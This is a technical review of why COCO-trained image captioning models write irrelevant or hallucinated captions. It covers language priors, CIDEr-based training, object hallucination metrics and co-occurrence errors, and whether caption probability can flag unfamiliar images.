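In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen and colleagues use a simple model of word use that separates what a photograph contains from what workers mention. They treat the probability that a worker uses a word as the probability that the thing is in the photograph multiplied by the probability that a worker mentions it if it is there. They assume that nobody mentions a thing that is absent.

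Suppose a kitchen photograph clearly shows a doorknob, and annotators mention doorknobs in one of every hundred such photographs. A perfect captioning model would give "doorknob" a probability of 0.01, even though it detects the doorknob with certainty. A person asked about the patch containing the doorknob would use the word almost every time, so the model's probability is about a hundred times too low for that region. Training on more COCO captions would only bring the model's estimate closer to 0.01, because that is the correct probability for COCO.

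Passing the model a crop of the doorknob doesn't change the target either. It still estimates what an annotator would write about a complete photograph that looked like the crop. COCO photographs nearly always contain something to mention, because the collectors searched for particular objects. One that is mostly grass probably also shows a sheep, a dog or a frisbee player. If the encoder's features for a crop of plain grass resemble its features for such photographs, a caption that mentions a frisbee player is a reasonable guess for a COCO photograph, even though there is no frisbee player in the crop.

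### How common a sentence is, and what the image adds

Bayes' rule splits the log probability of a caption into two parts:

log p(S | I) = log p(S) + log [p(I | S) / p(I)]

The first part is the language prior, how probable the sentence is before taking the image into account. The second is the image's evidence. It is positive if images like this one are more common with caption S than they are in general, and negative if they are less common. In a comparison of two sentences for the same image, p(I) cancels out:

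p(S₁ | I) / p(S₂ | I) = [p(S₁) / p(S₂)] × [p(I | S₁) / p(I | S₂)]

Suppose a stock sentence about a man and a frisbee has a prior probability of 0.02, and the correct sentence, about a patch of lawn, has a prior of 0.0001. The stock sentence is 200 times as probable before the image is considered. If the image's evidence favours the correct sentence by 1,000 to 1, the correct sentence becomes 5 times as probable as the stock one. If the evidence favours it by only 20 to 1, the stock sentence is still 10 times as probable. This second case is the worrying one, because the model still writes about a man with a frisbee even though the image has shifted its probabilities quite strongly towards the correct sentence. With no evidence either way, the stock sentence remains 200 times as probable.

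The prior is useful for COCO images. If a blurred animal on a sofa in a COCO image could be a dog or a fox, "dog" is the better guess because COCO has many more dogs. The prior can cause errors when it comes from one kind of task and the image comes from another.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, worked out what should happen in that case. They assume that the images belonging to any given sentence look the same in training and in use, and that only the frequency of the sentences changes. Then

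p_use(S | I) ∝ p_train(S | I) × p_use(S) / p_train(S)

Suppose that people who describe patches would write the lawn sentence as often as the frisbee sentence. Correcting for this multiplies the odds of the lawn sentence by 200, so even with the weaker evidence of 20 to 1, it is now 20 times as likely as the frisbee sentence. Scoring captions by pointwise mutual information follows the same reasoning, since it divides out the prior. The correction assumes that the evidence stays the same, which may not hold for crops, because a patch of lawn that fills the frame doesn't look like the lawn in a typical photograph.

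Lin, Chen and colleagues estimated the prior by averaging a model's probabilities for a sentence over a sample of training images. They found that images of pure random noise also gave robust estimates. *VLIS* (2023) uses two images for a similar purpose, one all black and one all white. If noise is a good substitute for real photographs, these models must revert to something like their training captions when the image contains nothing. This fits the hypothesis about constant predictions, and the evidence comes from vision-language models, which write text about images. However, these models were trained on much broader data than COCO, and the estimates only had to be good enough for choosing between candidate captions.

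The same work suggests that models give the prior too much weight even on familiar images. Reducing the prior's influence improved how well captions were matched to images in the models' own training data, and Lin, Chen and colleagues concluded that the models had learned biased estimates of p(S | I).

A model can choose a wrong sentence because the evidence from the image is misleading, as well as because it is weak. A dark fin above the water might resemble the birds in COCO's sea photographs so closely that the image itself favours "bird". Correcting for the prior wouldn't help then, because the error is in the image evidence. The familiar objects that models invent give some clues about whether an error came from the prior or the evidence.

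### How early words commit later ones

The prior also affects word choice within a caption, because the model predicts each word partly from the words before it. An early mistake therefore changes which words are likely to come next. After "a man throwing a", COCO's captions continue with "frisbee" or "baseball" and almost never with "lawn". A model that has begun to caption a patch of grass this way will give "frisbee" a high probability even though the patch shows no frisbee. *MASS* (2025) describes the general problem that a model can give a word a high probability because the word often followed the same opening in training, whether or not it matches the image.

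*Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators* (Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri, 2018) computed how much a small change in the image's features would change the probability of the next word in four model designs trained on COCO, and compared this with the effect of a small change in the previous word. The effect of the previous word was about ten times as large. The two inputs are different kinds of vector, so the exact ratio may not mean much.

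The change in the image's influence along the sentence is easier to interpret. In nine-word captions, the image mattered most for the second word and the last, which are usually nouns. It mattered less for the last word than for the second, even though the last word is a noun more often (89% of the time, against 77%). When Tanti and colleagues kept the words the same but replaced the image with the most dissimilar one in the test set, the model's predictions also changed most at the nouns.

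The decline may occur partly because the decoder's memory loses the image as it fills up with words. This can't be the whole explanation, because the decline also occurred in a design that keeps the image out of this memory and adds it again at every word. Tanti and colleagues concluded that the words already in the caption become more predictive as it grows. None of the four designs used attention, so newer models may rely on the image for longer.

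Maximum likelihood training makes it harder for the model to recover from its own early mistakes. During training, the earlier words always come from a human caption and are nearly always true of the photograph, but in use they come from the model, which hasn't been trained to continue a sentence that has gone wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Vinyals and colleagues reduced it with scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces some of the human words with the model's own during training. This raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap in sequences of up to four words, by up to 1.5 points on COCO. Beam search also helps, by keeping alternatives to the first few words for longer.

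### Training directly on CIDEr

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* introduced a second stage of training that became common. The model first learns by maximum likelihood. It then writes whole sentences for the training photographs, and training makes the sentences with high CIDEr scores more probable. The quantity to minimise is the negative of the expected score:

L(θ) = −E[r(S)], with S drawn from p(S | I; θ)

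where r(S) is the sentence's CIDEr-D score against the human captions. For each photograph, the procedure draws one sentence S at random from the model and also takes the sentence Ŝ that greedy search would return. It then changes the parameters in proportion to

[r(S) − r(Ŝ)] × ∇ log p(S | I; θ)

∇ log p is the direction in which to move the parameters to make S more probable. If Ŝ scores 0.9, an S that scores 1.1 gives a difference of 0.2 and becomes more probable, while an S that scores 0.7 gives a difference of −0.2 and becomes less probable. The model is called "self-critical" because the baseline, Ŝ, is its own usual caption.

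This removes exposure bias, since the model now learns from sentences it began itself. The training also scores each sentence as a whole. For a model that represents each photograph as a single vector, CIDEr on 5,000 COCO test photographs rose from 90.9 to 106.3 with greedy search.

But L is still an average over COCO's photographs, with no terms for cartoons or image regions, and the reward still comes from captions of whole scenes. Training still doesn't encourage refusals either. A refusal would share almost no informative words with the human captions, so its CIDEr score would be near zero. The model would also hardly ever sample a refusal, so training would have almost none to reward.

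A reward can encourage a model to abstain if it penalizes wrong answers more than abstaining. In one experiment, Kang, Wallace and colleagues gave a language model 2 points for a correct answer to a four-option question and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess earned −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain when there was no penalty for abstaining. CIDEr can't fall below zero, so a wrong caption never scores worse than a refusal.

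Training on a score also produces whatever the score favours. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* reports that fragments such as "with a" dominated the gains in the score until the end-of-sentence marker was counted as a word. Training on METEOR, another caption metric, raised the METEOR score but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5.

The team also shows captions for a few photographs of familiar objects in odd places, including a red car standing in water. An ensemble of four single-vector models captioned the car "a person on a boat in the water" after maximum likelihood training and "a man riding a boat in the water" after training on CIDEr. The average log probability per word rose from −0.85 to −0.13, so the typical word went from a probability of about 0.43 to 0.88 while the caption stayed wrong. The probabilities also rose for a correct caption of a bird in an ordinary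 COCO photograph, so the increase doesn't depend on whether the caption is right.

Models with attention mentioned the red car under both kinds of training. For another photograph, of a boat against a building, only the attention models trained on CIDEr named the boat. The team's general impression was that training on CIDEr made attention models more accurate on such images. A few chosen examples can't establish this, but they show that the second stage sometimes helps on unusual images even though nothing in the reward requires it.

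### Permitted is not the same as frequent

The mathematics so far shows that a model can reach the best possible value of its objective and still write irrelevant captions for unfamiliar images, such as cartoons. A model could also reach that value and write excellent captions for all of them, so only experiments can show which outcome occurs and how often.

Shalev and colleagues ran a test that isolates a change in the images. They trained several designs on COCO by maximum likelihood, damaged the COCO test photographs in four ways, and scored the new captions against the original human ones. The objects, the references and the scoring scale all stayed the same, which avoids most of the problems of comparing CIDEr across datasets. These are the scores for four of the designs, on the scale where 1.16 means 116:

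| Model | Original | JPEG compression | Salt-and-pepper noise | Snow | Cartoon effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Tell | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Top-Down | 1.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| ORT | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GET | 1.30 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Sentences made of randomly drawn words scored 0.06, and Top-Down and ORT scored barely higher on the compressed photographs. On the snowy and cartoon-like ones, all four models kept between a quarter and two fifths of their original scores, so their captions still depended partly on the images. The failure is therefore common under some changes and less complete under others. The table doesn't give an exact failure rate, because CIDEr doesn't count irrelevant captions and strong compression can make things hard for people to see too.

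The ranking of the models also changes. Show-Tell scores lowest of the four on the original photographs and highest on the compressed ones, while ORT falls from second to last. The differences on the compressed photographs are small. Still, all four models were trained with the same objective on the same captions, and doing better on the original photographs didn't make a model better on the compressed ones.

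## Why do wrong captions name familiar objects that are not there?

Naming an object that is not in the image is called object hallucination. The objects that captioning models add by mistake usually fit the scene. A caption of a kitchen may mention a sink that isn't there, but hardly ever a surfboard. Most explanations start from which objects appeared together in the training photographs.

Suppose that 1,000 training photographs show a computer keyboard, that 950 of them also show a mouse, and that annotators mention every mouse. A model that can always tell whether a mouse is present can predict each mention with certainty, so its average log probability is 0. A model that ignores the mouse's pixels and gives "mouse" a probability of 0.95 beside any keyboard averages −0.20, far better than the −0.69 it would get with a probability of 0.5. Once a model has learned this association, learning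 to detect the mouse adds little to the likelihood that training maximizes. A model that relies on the association would mention a mouse beside every keyboard, so its captions would be wrong for 5% of these training photographs and for any other photograph of a keyboard without a mouse.

A model that associates keyboards with mice may name a mouse that is not there. The keyboard's visual features can make "mouse" more probable. Once the model has written "a keyboard and a", those words can have the same effect, whatever the image shows.

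### Counting the invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, a metric with two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = objects named but absent / all objects named

CHAIRₛ = sentences that name an absent object / all sentences

Both versions cover only COCO's 80 outlined classes. A list of synonyms maps words such as "player" to classes such as "person". An object counts as present if COCO has an outline for it or if any of the human captions mentions it. Both sources are necessary because people leave objects out of their captions, and because they write "table" for coffee tables, while the only tables COCO outlines are dining tables.

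For one photograph, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." There is no bench, so CHAIRᵢ, the fraction of named objects that are absent, is one in three, or 0.33. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which has no invented objects. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, and the correct one scored 0.54.

Rohrbach and colleagues then measured several models trained on COCO before and after the second stage of training, which rewards captions with high CIDEr scores. The last three models use attention.

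| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIRₛ before | CHAIRₛ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

Among the models trained by maximum likelihood, those with higher CIDEr scores usually invented fewer objects. This pattern didn't hold after training on CIDEr itself. TopDown's CIDEr rose by about 10 points, but the share of its captions with an invented object (CHAIRₛ) rose by more than half. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise such objects enough, and the bench example shows how that can happen. Training that rewarded captions a second network couldn't distinguish from human ones had the opposite effect, cutting CHAIRₛ from 10.7% to 8.2% while CIDEr fell from 100.4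 to 79.3.

These rates are for ordinary COCO photographs, so models name absent objects even when the images are familiar. CHAIR also ignores every object outside the 80 classes, as well as wrong colours, actions and numbers. A caption that names no objects gets a perfect score.

Furniture made up 20–50% of the invented objects. Dining tables were the most common invented object for nearly every model, frequently appearing after the words "sitting" or "top". "Kitchen" often came before an invented sink, and "laying" before an invented bed. Invented objects were also associated with real ones in the photograph, often laptops with cats and chairs with dogs.

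On average, the invented object was the sixth word of a nine-word caption, and by then the earlier words strongly suggest what comes next. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked the TopDown model from naming absent objects, the words after the blocked one also changed in 47.3% of cases. For example, wrongly mentioning a dog could lead the model to add a frisbee that was not there either.

### Familiar objects in new combinations

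If models rely on which objects usually appear together, they should make more mistakes on photographs with unfamiliar pairings. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this with a version of COCO in which no pair of objects appears in both the training captions and the test captions. TopDown's CHAIRₛ rose from 8.4% on the standard split to 11.3% on this one, and FC's rose from 15.4% to 21.3%. The two splits also use different training and test photographs, so the new pairings may not explain the entire increase.

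In *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*, Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019) tested captioning models on 24 pairs made of a noun and an adjective or verb, such as "white horse" and "a man eating". They removed every example of a pair from COCO's training data but kept examples of each word without the other. A model could therefore learn about horses and white things, but not white horses. They then had the model write five captions for each photograph of a missing pair and counted how often at least one caption contained the pair.

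An early attention model, Show, Attend and Tell, succeeded for 3.0% of photographs, and the stronger Up-Down model succeeded for 6.5%. With the full training data, Up-Down reached 33.3%. Even that score is low, partly because people don't reliably mention these pairs either. When at least one of the five human captions for a photograph contained the pair, an average of only 1.57 of the five did.

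When the models failed, they usually didn't hallucinate but named the objects correctly and left out the combination missing from the training data. For example, they wrote "a man sitting with a plate of food" for a man who was eating. Training statistics can therefore cause a model to omit a true description as well as add a false one.

Nikolaus and colleagues also trained a model that only matches images with existing captions. When the pairs were removed from its training data, it succeeded for 46.3% of photographs, compared with 47.0% with the full data. They concluded that the language component causes most of the failure, because it gives unseen combinations a low probability. But matching is easier than writing a caption. The model had to pick out a photograph's own captions from among those of 1,000 other images, and a fence or a blue sky could identify the right ones even if the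 model had not recognised a white horse.

Better evidence comes from a model that Nikolaus and colleagues trained both to write captions and to match them with images. Using the matching part to reorder the finished candidates raised the model's success rate from 6.5% to 13.2%. Captions with the missing pair were already among the candidates, but the writing part had ranked them too low. Reordering still recovered only a quarter of the drop from 33.3% to 6.5%.

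Similar errors occur with real photographs of odd scenes. In *Adversarial Semantic Alignment for Improved Image Captions*, Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues (2018) collected five captions each for 269 images of objects outside their usual context. For an image of a black car stuck on top of a metal road barrier, their COCO-trained model wrote "a black car parked on the side of the road", which names the car correctly but puts it in a familiar situation. For a person hanging from a street sign, it wrote "a man is walking down the street with a sign".

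The model's CIDEr score was 101.6 on COCO and 42.2 on the odd images, but the change of reference captions probably accounts for part of the drop, so comparing models on the same images is more informative. Attention, which gives the model more detailed visual information, raised CIDEr by 16% on COCO and 32% on the odd images, where knowing which objects usually appear together is misleading. Training on CIDEr, which rewards closer imitation of COCO's captions, raised the score by 14% on COCO but only 7% on the odd images.

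### How far copying goes

A system can score well on COCO just by copying captions from the training set. Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015) built such a system in *Language Models for Image Captioning*. For each test photograph, it found the 90 most similar training photographs, pooled their captions (about 450), and returned the one that shared the most word sequences with the others. Its BLEU score was 26.0, compared with 25.7 for both a neural model much like Show and Tell and the best previously published system. Copying a caption from the single most similar photograph scored only 11.2.

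Such a consensus caption describes what is typical of the neighbours. If most photographs of dogs on lawns include a frisbee, the system will also mention a frisbee when captioning a dog on an empty lawn, although it has not misidentified any object. In a follow-up, *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) entered the method on COCO's official test server, where it came second of eight systems by CIDEr, scoring 0.886 against 0.854 for human captions.

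Similar scores don't prove that neural models work by looking up sentences. But 60.3% of the neural model's captions were word-for-word copies of training captions, compared with 4.8% of human ones, and its results depended on familiarity in much the same way. These are the BLEU scores for test photographs grouped by how closely they resembled the training photographs:

| System | Least similar fifth | Most similar fifth |
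|---|---|---|
| Copying from neighbours | 18.4 | 33.2 |
| Neural model | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| Word detector with separate sentence writer | 20.9 | 29.9 |

The last system first predicts which words suit the image, then arranges them into sentences and checks these against the image. It did worse than the other systems on familiar photographs but better on unfamiliar ones. People rated 34.0% of its captions at least as good as a human's, compared with 29.0% for the neural model and 27.6% for the copying system.

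### Hiding the object

A more direct test is to hide an object and leave its surroundings visible. *See or Guess* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covered objects with black boxes in photographs from COCO and Flickr30k. In one photograph, a little girl walks away from her bicycle. When the girl was covered, BLIP, a vision-language model with broad pretraining, wrote "A little boy is walking down a path."

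A black box on a path may suggest that a person was standing there, but it doesn't show whether the person was a boy. To study such guesses, Cao and colleagues trained BLIP on a version of Flickr30k with about five captions mentioning men or boys for every one mentioning women or girls. On 2,034 test photographs of women and girls, the model described them as male 13.9% of the time when they were visible and 38.3% of the time when they were covered. In a few other examples, an image generator had replaced the object with something else, so there was no box to suggest a person. The baseline sometimes described a person anyway, as in "A person flying a kite in a field" for a picture of a feather.

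Their remedy adds covered images to the training. Take a photograph of a man training a black poodle. With the poodle covered, the model's own caption is "A man in a yellow shirt is stretching in a field." At each position in that caption, the training compares how probable the words "black poodle" are with the original image I and with the covered image I*:

effect = average over positions i of [log p(phrase | I, S*₍<ᵢ₎) − log p(phrase | I*, S*₍<ᵢ₎)]

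Here S*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the words of the covered-image caption before position i. Training raises this difference while continuing to raise the probability of the human captions. The preceding words are the same in both terms, so this difference, called the "natural direct effect", comes only from the image. A second version, the "total effect", uses the human caption's words before position i in the first term, so it also includes what the image contributes through earlier words.

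The direct version usually worked better. These are the percentages of captions that still mentioned the covered object:

| Model and test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 12.1 | 9.5 |
| BLIP, COCO | 33.7 | 30.4 |
| BLIP-2, COCO | 30.3 | 29.3 |
| ClipCap, COCO | 64.1 | 63.0 |

The gain is modest, about a tenth for BLIP on COCO and much less for the other two models there. The rate of calling covered women and girls male fell from 38.3% to 34.3%. BLIP's CIDEr score on ordinary COCO photographs barely changed, from 153.4 to 153.7, so the training did not reduce its performance on familiar images. However, the main test used the same kind of black box as the training, and only a few examples with replaced objects suggest that the improvement extends to other edits.

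*Let There Be a Clock on the Beach* (Biten, 2022) changed the co-occurrence statistics of the training data. The method turns a training sentence such as "a person is playing with a dog" into "a fork is playing with a dog" and makes the same swap in the model's input object labels. Breaking up the pairings this way improved CHAIR without extra training data or a larger model, which is good evidence that learned pairings cause some of the hallucination. However, Cao and colleagues found that on the covered images, the method helped BLIP only slightly on COCO, from 33.7% to 33.1%, and made ClipCap slightly worse.

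### Misreading the picture or completing the sentence

The encoder can also cause a caption to name the wrong object. TopDown captioned one photograph "A cat laying on the ground with a frisbee." The photograph did show a frisbee, but the animal wasn't a cat. The encoder probably misidentified the animal, with little influence from the language prior. The prior seems the more likely cause of the error in "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", where there was no fork.

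To tell these cases apart, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two helper models. One lists objects using only the captioning model's visual features, and the other predicts the next word from the sentence so far, without the image. For the broccoli photograph, the image helper listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language helper's top prediction was "fork".

"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" compared five versions of the TopDown captioning model, from the full model to one with most of its parts removed. The versions that named more absent objects made mistakes more like those of a model that predicts each word from the preceding words alone, while the versions that named fewer made mistakes more like those of a model that predicts objects from the image alone. But mistakes that look like language mistakes can also come from poor visual input, because a model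 that gets less information from the image relies more on which words usually appear together in captions. Removing the visual features for separate parts of the image raised CHAIRₛ, the share of captions that name an absent object, from 14.2% to 25.7%.

Covering an object rules out the explanation that the encoder misidentified the object's pixels, since it never receives them. But the encoder can still respond to the surroundings. An encoder trained on thousands of kitchen images may produce sink-like features for any kitchen. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) similarly argues that learned object pairings cause vision-language models to misrecognise objects. Co-occurrence and misrecognition are therefore not always competing explanations.

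In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to test the encoder alone. They collected questions about COCO photographs, of the form "Is there an elephant in the image?", that LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, had answered wrongly. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, so they could compare each image with the text "A photo of a [object]" without using the language model. The encoder was right in 83% of these cases, and they concluded that hallucinations come mainly from the language decoder.

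Their other figures don't support this conclusion for invented objects. The encoder's precision was 83.7% and its recall 98.3%. If a positive answer means the object is present, as is usual for this test, then about 82 of every 100 wrong answers missed an object that was there, and only 18 reported one that wasn't. The encoder correctly classified about 80 of the 82 but only about 3 of the 18. Always answering "yes" would have been right 82% of the time. A different threshold might shift the balance, but as it stands the experiment mostly shows that the decoder can overlook objects the encoder has detected.

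Ren and colleagues also found that LLaVA's wrong answers were closer to what its language model predicted without an image than its right answers were. This is consistent with the language model having a strong prior, but weak evidence from the image encoder would have the same effect.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separated the causes better in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*. They covered one object in each of 500 COCO training photographs and asked 11 vision-language models whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly answered no for 49.0% of the covered objects, and most of the other models did so for 64–78%. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect objects from the models' internal features. Even in the last layer before the output, the probes were right about covered photographs 94.9% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the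 models' own answers. Much of the correct information had reached the end of the network but was lost when the final step turned it into words.

That final step also favoured absent objects that usually appear with the ones in the image. In a photograph with a remote control, for example, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than other absent objects. Still, a probe that learns to detect one kind of object has an easier task than a model that must answer any question, and some of these models tend to answer yes. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered yes to 73% of the questions, though yes was correct for only 50%. Models that process images at flexible resolution mostly did better, while a larger language model helped little or not at all.

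### What newer models still get wrong

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tested vision-language models by asking them about objects instead of scoring their captions. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports that models do well when asked about objects that are present or random objects that are absent, but worse when the absent object usually appears with something in the picture. A general inability to see what is in the picture would not explain this difference.

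Ordinary images can hide the problem. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models given random noise instead of the image still averaged over 95% accuracy on the benchmark's questions about normal scenes, but were much less accurate on questions about scenes that defy expectations.

For *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to remove one of two things that usually appear together, such as the wheels under a skateboard. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, correctly answered 48.0% of the questions about the missing things, and Qwen3VL-32B correctly answered 64.5%. Asking these two models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy. Many of the questions are deliberately misleading, for example by asking what the missing wheels are made of. The error rates therefore include a tendency to accept a false premise and overstate how often a model would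 mention the wheels unprompted.

In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) erased an object from an image, left the objects that usually appear with it, and asked models whether the erased object was there. To correct for models that answer yes too readily, they also asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image and subtracted that error rate from the first. The difference is the extra error that the scene causes. Across 18 open models, this difference predicted how often each one affirmed absent objects in unedited COCO photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was almost the same after accounting for the tendency to answer yes.

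COCO has become an easy test of whether models report absent objects. Twenty-one open models answered question sets in which 80% of the questions were about an object that was absent from a photograph while objects that usually appear with it were present. On average, the models were wrong 7.8% of the time for COCO photographs, compared with 28.7% for Open Images and 26.4% for Objects365, another large collection of labelled photographs. Errors in the datasets' labels may explain some of the gap, and so may familiarity, because developers often train vision-language models on COCO.

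## Does the model's own confidence reveal an irrelevant caption?

A captioning model assigns a probability to every caption it writes. If captions of unfamiliar images get low probabilities, an application can withhold them and show the rest. Maximum likelihood training doesn't guarantee these low probabilities, because it sets no target for images unlike COCO's. Still, a model may spread its probability over more words when the image gives it little evidence, which would tend to lower the caption's probability. Shalev and colleagues tested whether this happens often enough to be useful, in the same study that measured the sharp drop in CIDEr on damaged COCO photographs.

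### One caption, word by word

Their score is the log probability of the finished caption, the sum of the log probabilities of its words. One uncertain word therefore lowers the score of the whole caption, even if the other words are predictable.

One example is a caption about a green dog with a frisbee, which the Top-Down model generated for an unfamiliar image. The model's confidence is low for the early words but high for the later ones, because "frisbee" is a likely continuation once the sentence contains "dog".

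Some invented probabilities show what this does to the score:

| Word | Unfamiliar image, "a green dog with a frisbee" | COCO photograph, "a brown dog with a frisbee" |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| green / brown | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| dog | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| with | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| frisbee | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Whole caption | 0.005 | 0.123 |

The model assigns "frisbee" a probability of 0.80 in both columns, so checking that word alone would not reveal a problem. But the whole caption is 24 times less probable for the unfamiliar image, because its score includes the model's lower confidence in the first few words.

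### Eight kinds of unfamiliar image

Shalev and colleagues trained six captioning models on COCO. Show-Tell and Top-Down have recurrent decoders, which update a running memory after each word. ORT, ETA, M2 and GET are transformers, which use attention to draw on all the earlier words directly.

Four of the eight test sets contained the damaged COCO photographs. The other four contained 5,000 images of random noise, 10,000 cartoon avatars published by Google, 4,067 photographs from Open Images showing objects such as camels, dolphins and cellos, and crops of those objects made using the dataset's bounding boxes.

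The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For comparison, the team trained an image classifier on COCO's object classes and used it to detect unfamiliar images with two existing methods. MSP scores each image by the probability of the classifier's top class. GODIN, a later method, modifies the classifier to better separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

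These are the AUROCs for the four captioning models with separate results for each set, and for the two classifier methods:

| Unfamiliar images | ORT | ETA | Top-Down | Show-Tell | MSP | GODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.965 | 0.954 | 0.899 | 0.969 |
| Cartoon avatars | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.912 | 0.963 |
| JPEG compression | 0.931 | 0.939 | 0.961 | 0.870 | 0.822 | 0.849 |
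| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.863 | 0.891 | 0.843 |
| Cartoon effect | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.725 | 0.852 | 0.741 |
| Snow | 0.829 | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.739 |
| Unknown objects in scenes | 0.769 | 0.755 | 0.736 | 0.727 | 0.641 | 0.706 |
| Cropped unknown objects | 0.767 | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.722 | 0.702 | 0.786 |

With all eight sets combined, the six captioning models reached 0.82 to 0.90, against 0.73 for MSP and 0.76 for GODIN. Versions trained on Flickr8K did about as well, at 0.81 to 0.89. These combined figures depend on the mix of images, and the avatars and noise, which make up 15,000 of them, are the easiest to detect. Few applications will receive an image of pure noise.

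The probability a model assigns to its caption helps reveal whether the caption is irrelevant, and it works best on images that look nothing like COCO's. It is much less reliable on ordinary photographs of a camel or a cello.

MSP beat all four captioning models on the cartoon effect, and GODIN beat all four on the crops, although Shalev and colleagues write that the captioning models outperformed the classifier on every set. Cropping raised GODIN's score from 0.706 to 0.786, perhaps because classifiers usually handle images filled by one object.

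### Crops, and what they leave open

Crops were about as hard to detect as full scenes, even though they differ from COCO in both the object and the framing. Cropping changed the four captioning models' AUROCs by less than 0.03 and slightly lowered two of them.

Two effects may be cancelling each other out. A crop removes a familiar background, such as a beach or kitchen, that the model could have described confidently, which should lower the caption's probability. But a large single object also tends to produce COCO's stock opening, "a close up of a", which is easy to predict and should raise the probability. The experiment can't test this because it has no crops of familiar objects, such as dogs and chairs, to show how much tight framing affects the score when the object is well known. Its AUROC of about 0.77 therefore measures the combined effect of new objects and tight framing.

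The list of 38 unknown objects also contains some familiar ones. It includes forks, which are one of COCO's 80 classes and one of the classes the comparison classifier learned. It also includes eggs, grapes and balloons, which COCO doesn't outline but its photographs may well show. These objects would make the familiar and unfamiliar groups look more alike, so the true AUROCs for these two sets could be somewhat higher.

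### Which words carry the warning

Shalev and colleagues sorted the caption words by part of speech and compared their average probabilities. In every model, nouns, verbs and adjectives were less probable in captions of unfamiliar images than in captions of familiar ones. Words such as "a", "of" and "there" had about the same probability in both.

When a caption begins "a man holding a", hundreds of nouns could grammatically come next. The model has to use the image to choose between them, and weak evidence leaves the probability spread over many. But after "in front", the next word is almost certainly "of", whether the image is a clear photograph or noise. Such predictable words make up a large part of a caption, but the model's confidence in them is almost no evidence that the caption fits the image.

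In preliminary tests, the team gave these visually grounded words more weight during training. Detection improved and performance on familiar images didn't change, though the paper gives no figures for this.

The way the model picks a sentence matters as well. These are Top-Down's AUROCs with four decoding methods:

| Unfamiliar images | Beam search (10) | Greedy | Nucleus sampling | Top-10 sampling |
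|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.965 | 0.809 | 0.911 | 0.657 |
| Cartoon avatars | 0.980 | 0.892 | 0.865 | 0.566 |
| JPEG compression | 0.961 | 0.935 | 0.892 | 0.657 |
| Cropped unknown objects | 0.759 | 0.708 | 0.760 | 0.549 |

Top-10 sampling draws each word at random from the ten most probable, so even a caption of an ordinary COCO photograph can contain improbable words. That lowers the scores of familiar images and makes them harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones, so the detector does barely better than guessing on crops. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, here 0.8. When one word has a probability of 0.9, the group contains only that word, so the method adds little randomness where the model is confident.

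Beam search probably does better than greedy search because it less often gives a familiar photograph an improbable caption, so a low score is more likely to result from the image than from the search.

### An unfamiliar image is not the same as a wrong caption

AUROC in this study measures whether the score separates two groups of images, not whether it separates good captions from bad ones. A model might correctly describe a camel's surroundings in an unfamiliar image, or invent a bench in a familiar park. The Open Images photographs and their crops had no human captions to compare with, so nobody scored the models' captions for them.

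The damaged photographs do have human captions, and the kinds of damage that led to worse captions were also easier to detect. Top-Down, ORT, ETA and Show-Tell all had their lowest CIDEr on the compressed photographs, followed by those with salt-and-pepper noise, and these two sets were also the easiest to detect, in the same order. For Top-Down, ORT and ETA, the cartoon effect came third and snow last on both measures, while Show-Tell had these two in the reverse order on both.

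This is fairly good evidence that a caption's probability falls with its quality, at least on average over thousands of images. It is weaker evidence about any single caption, since severe damage could lower average probability and quality even if probability didn't distinguish good captions from bad ones within a set.

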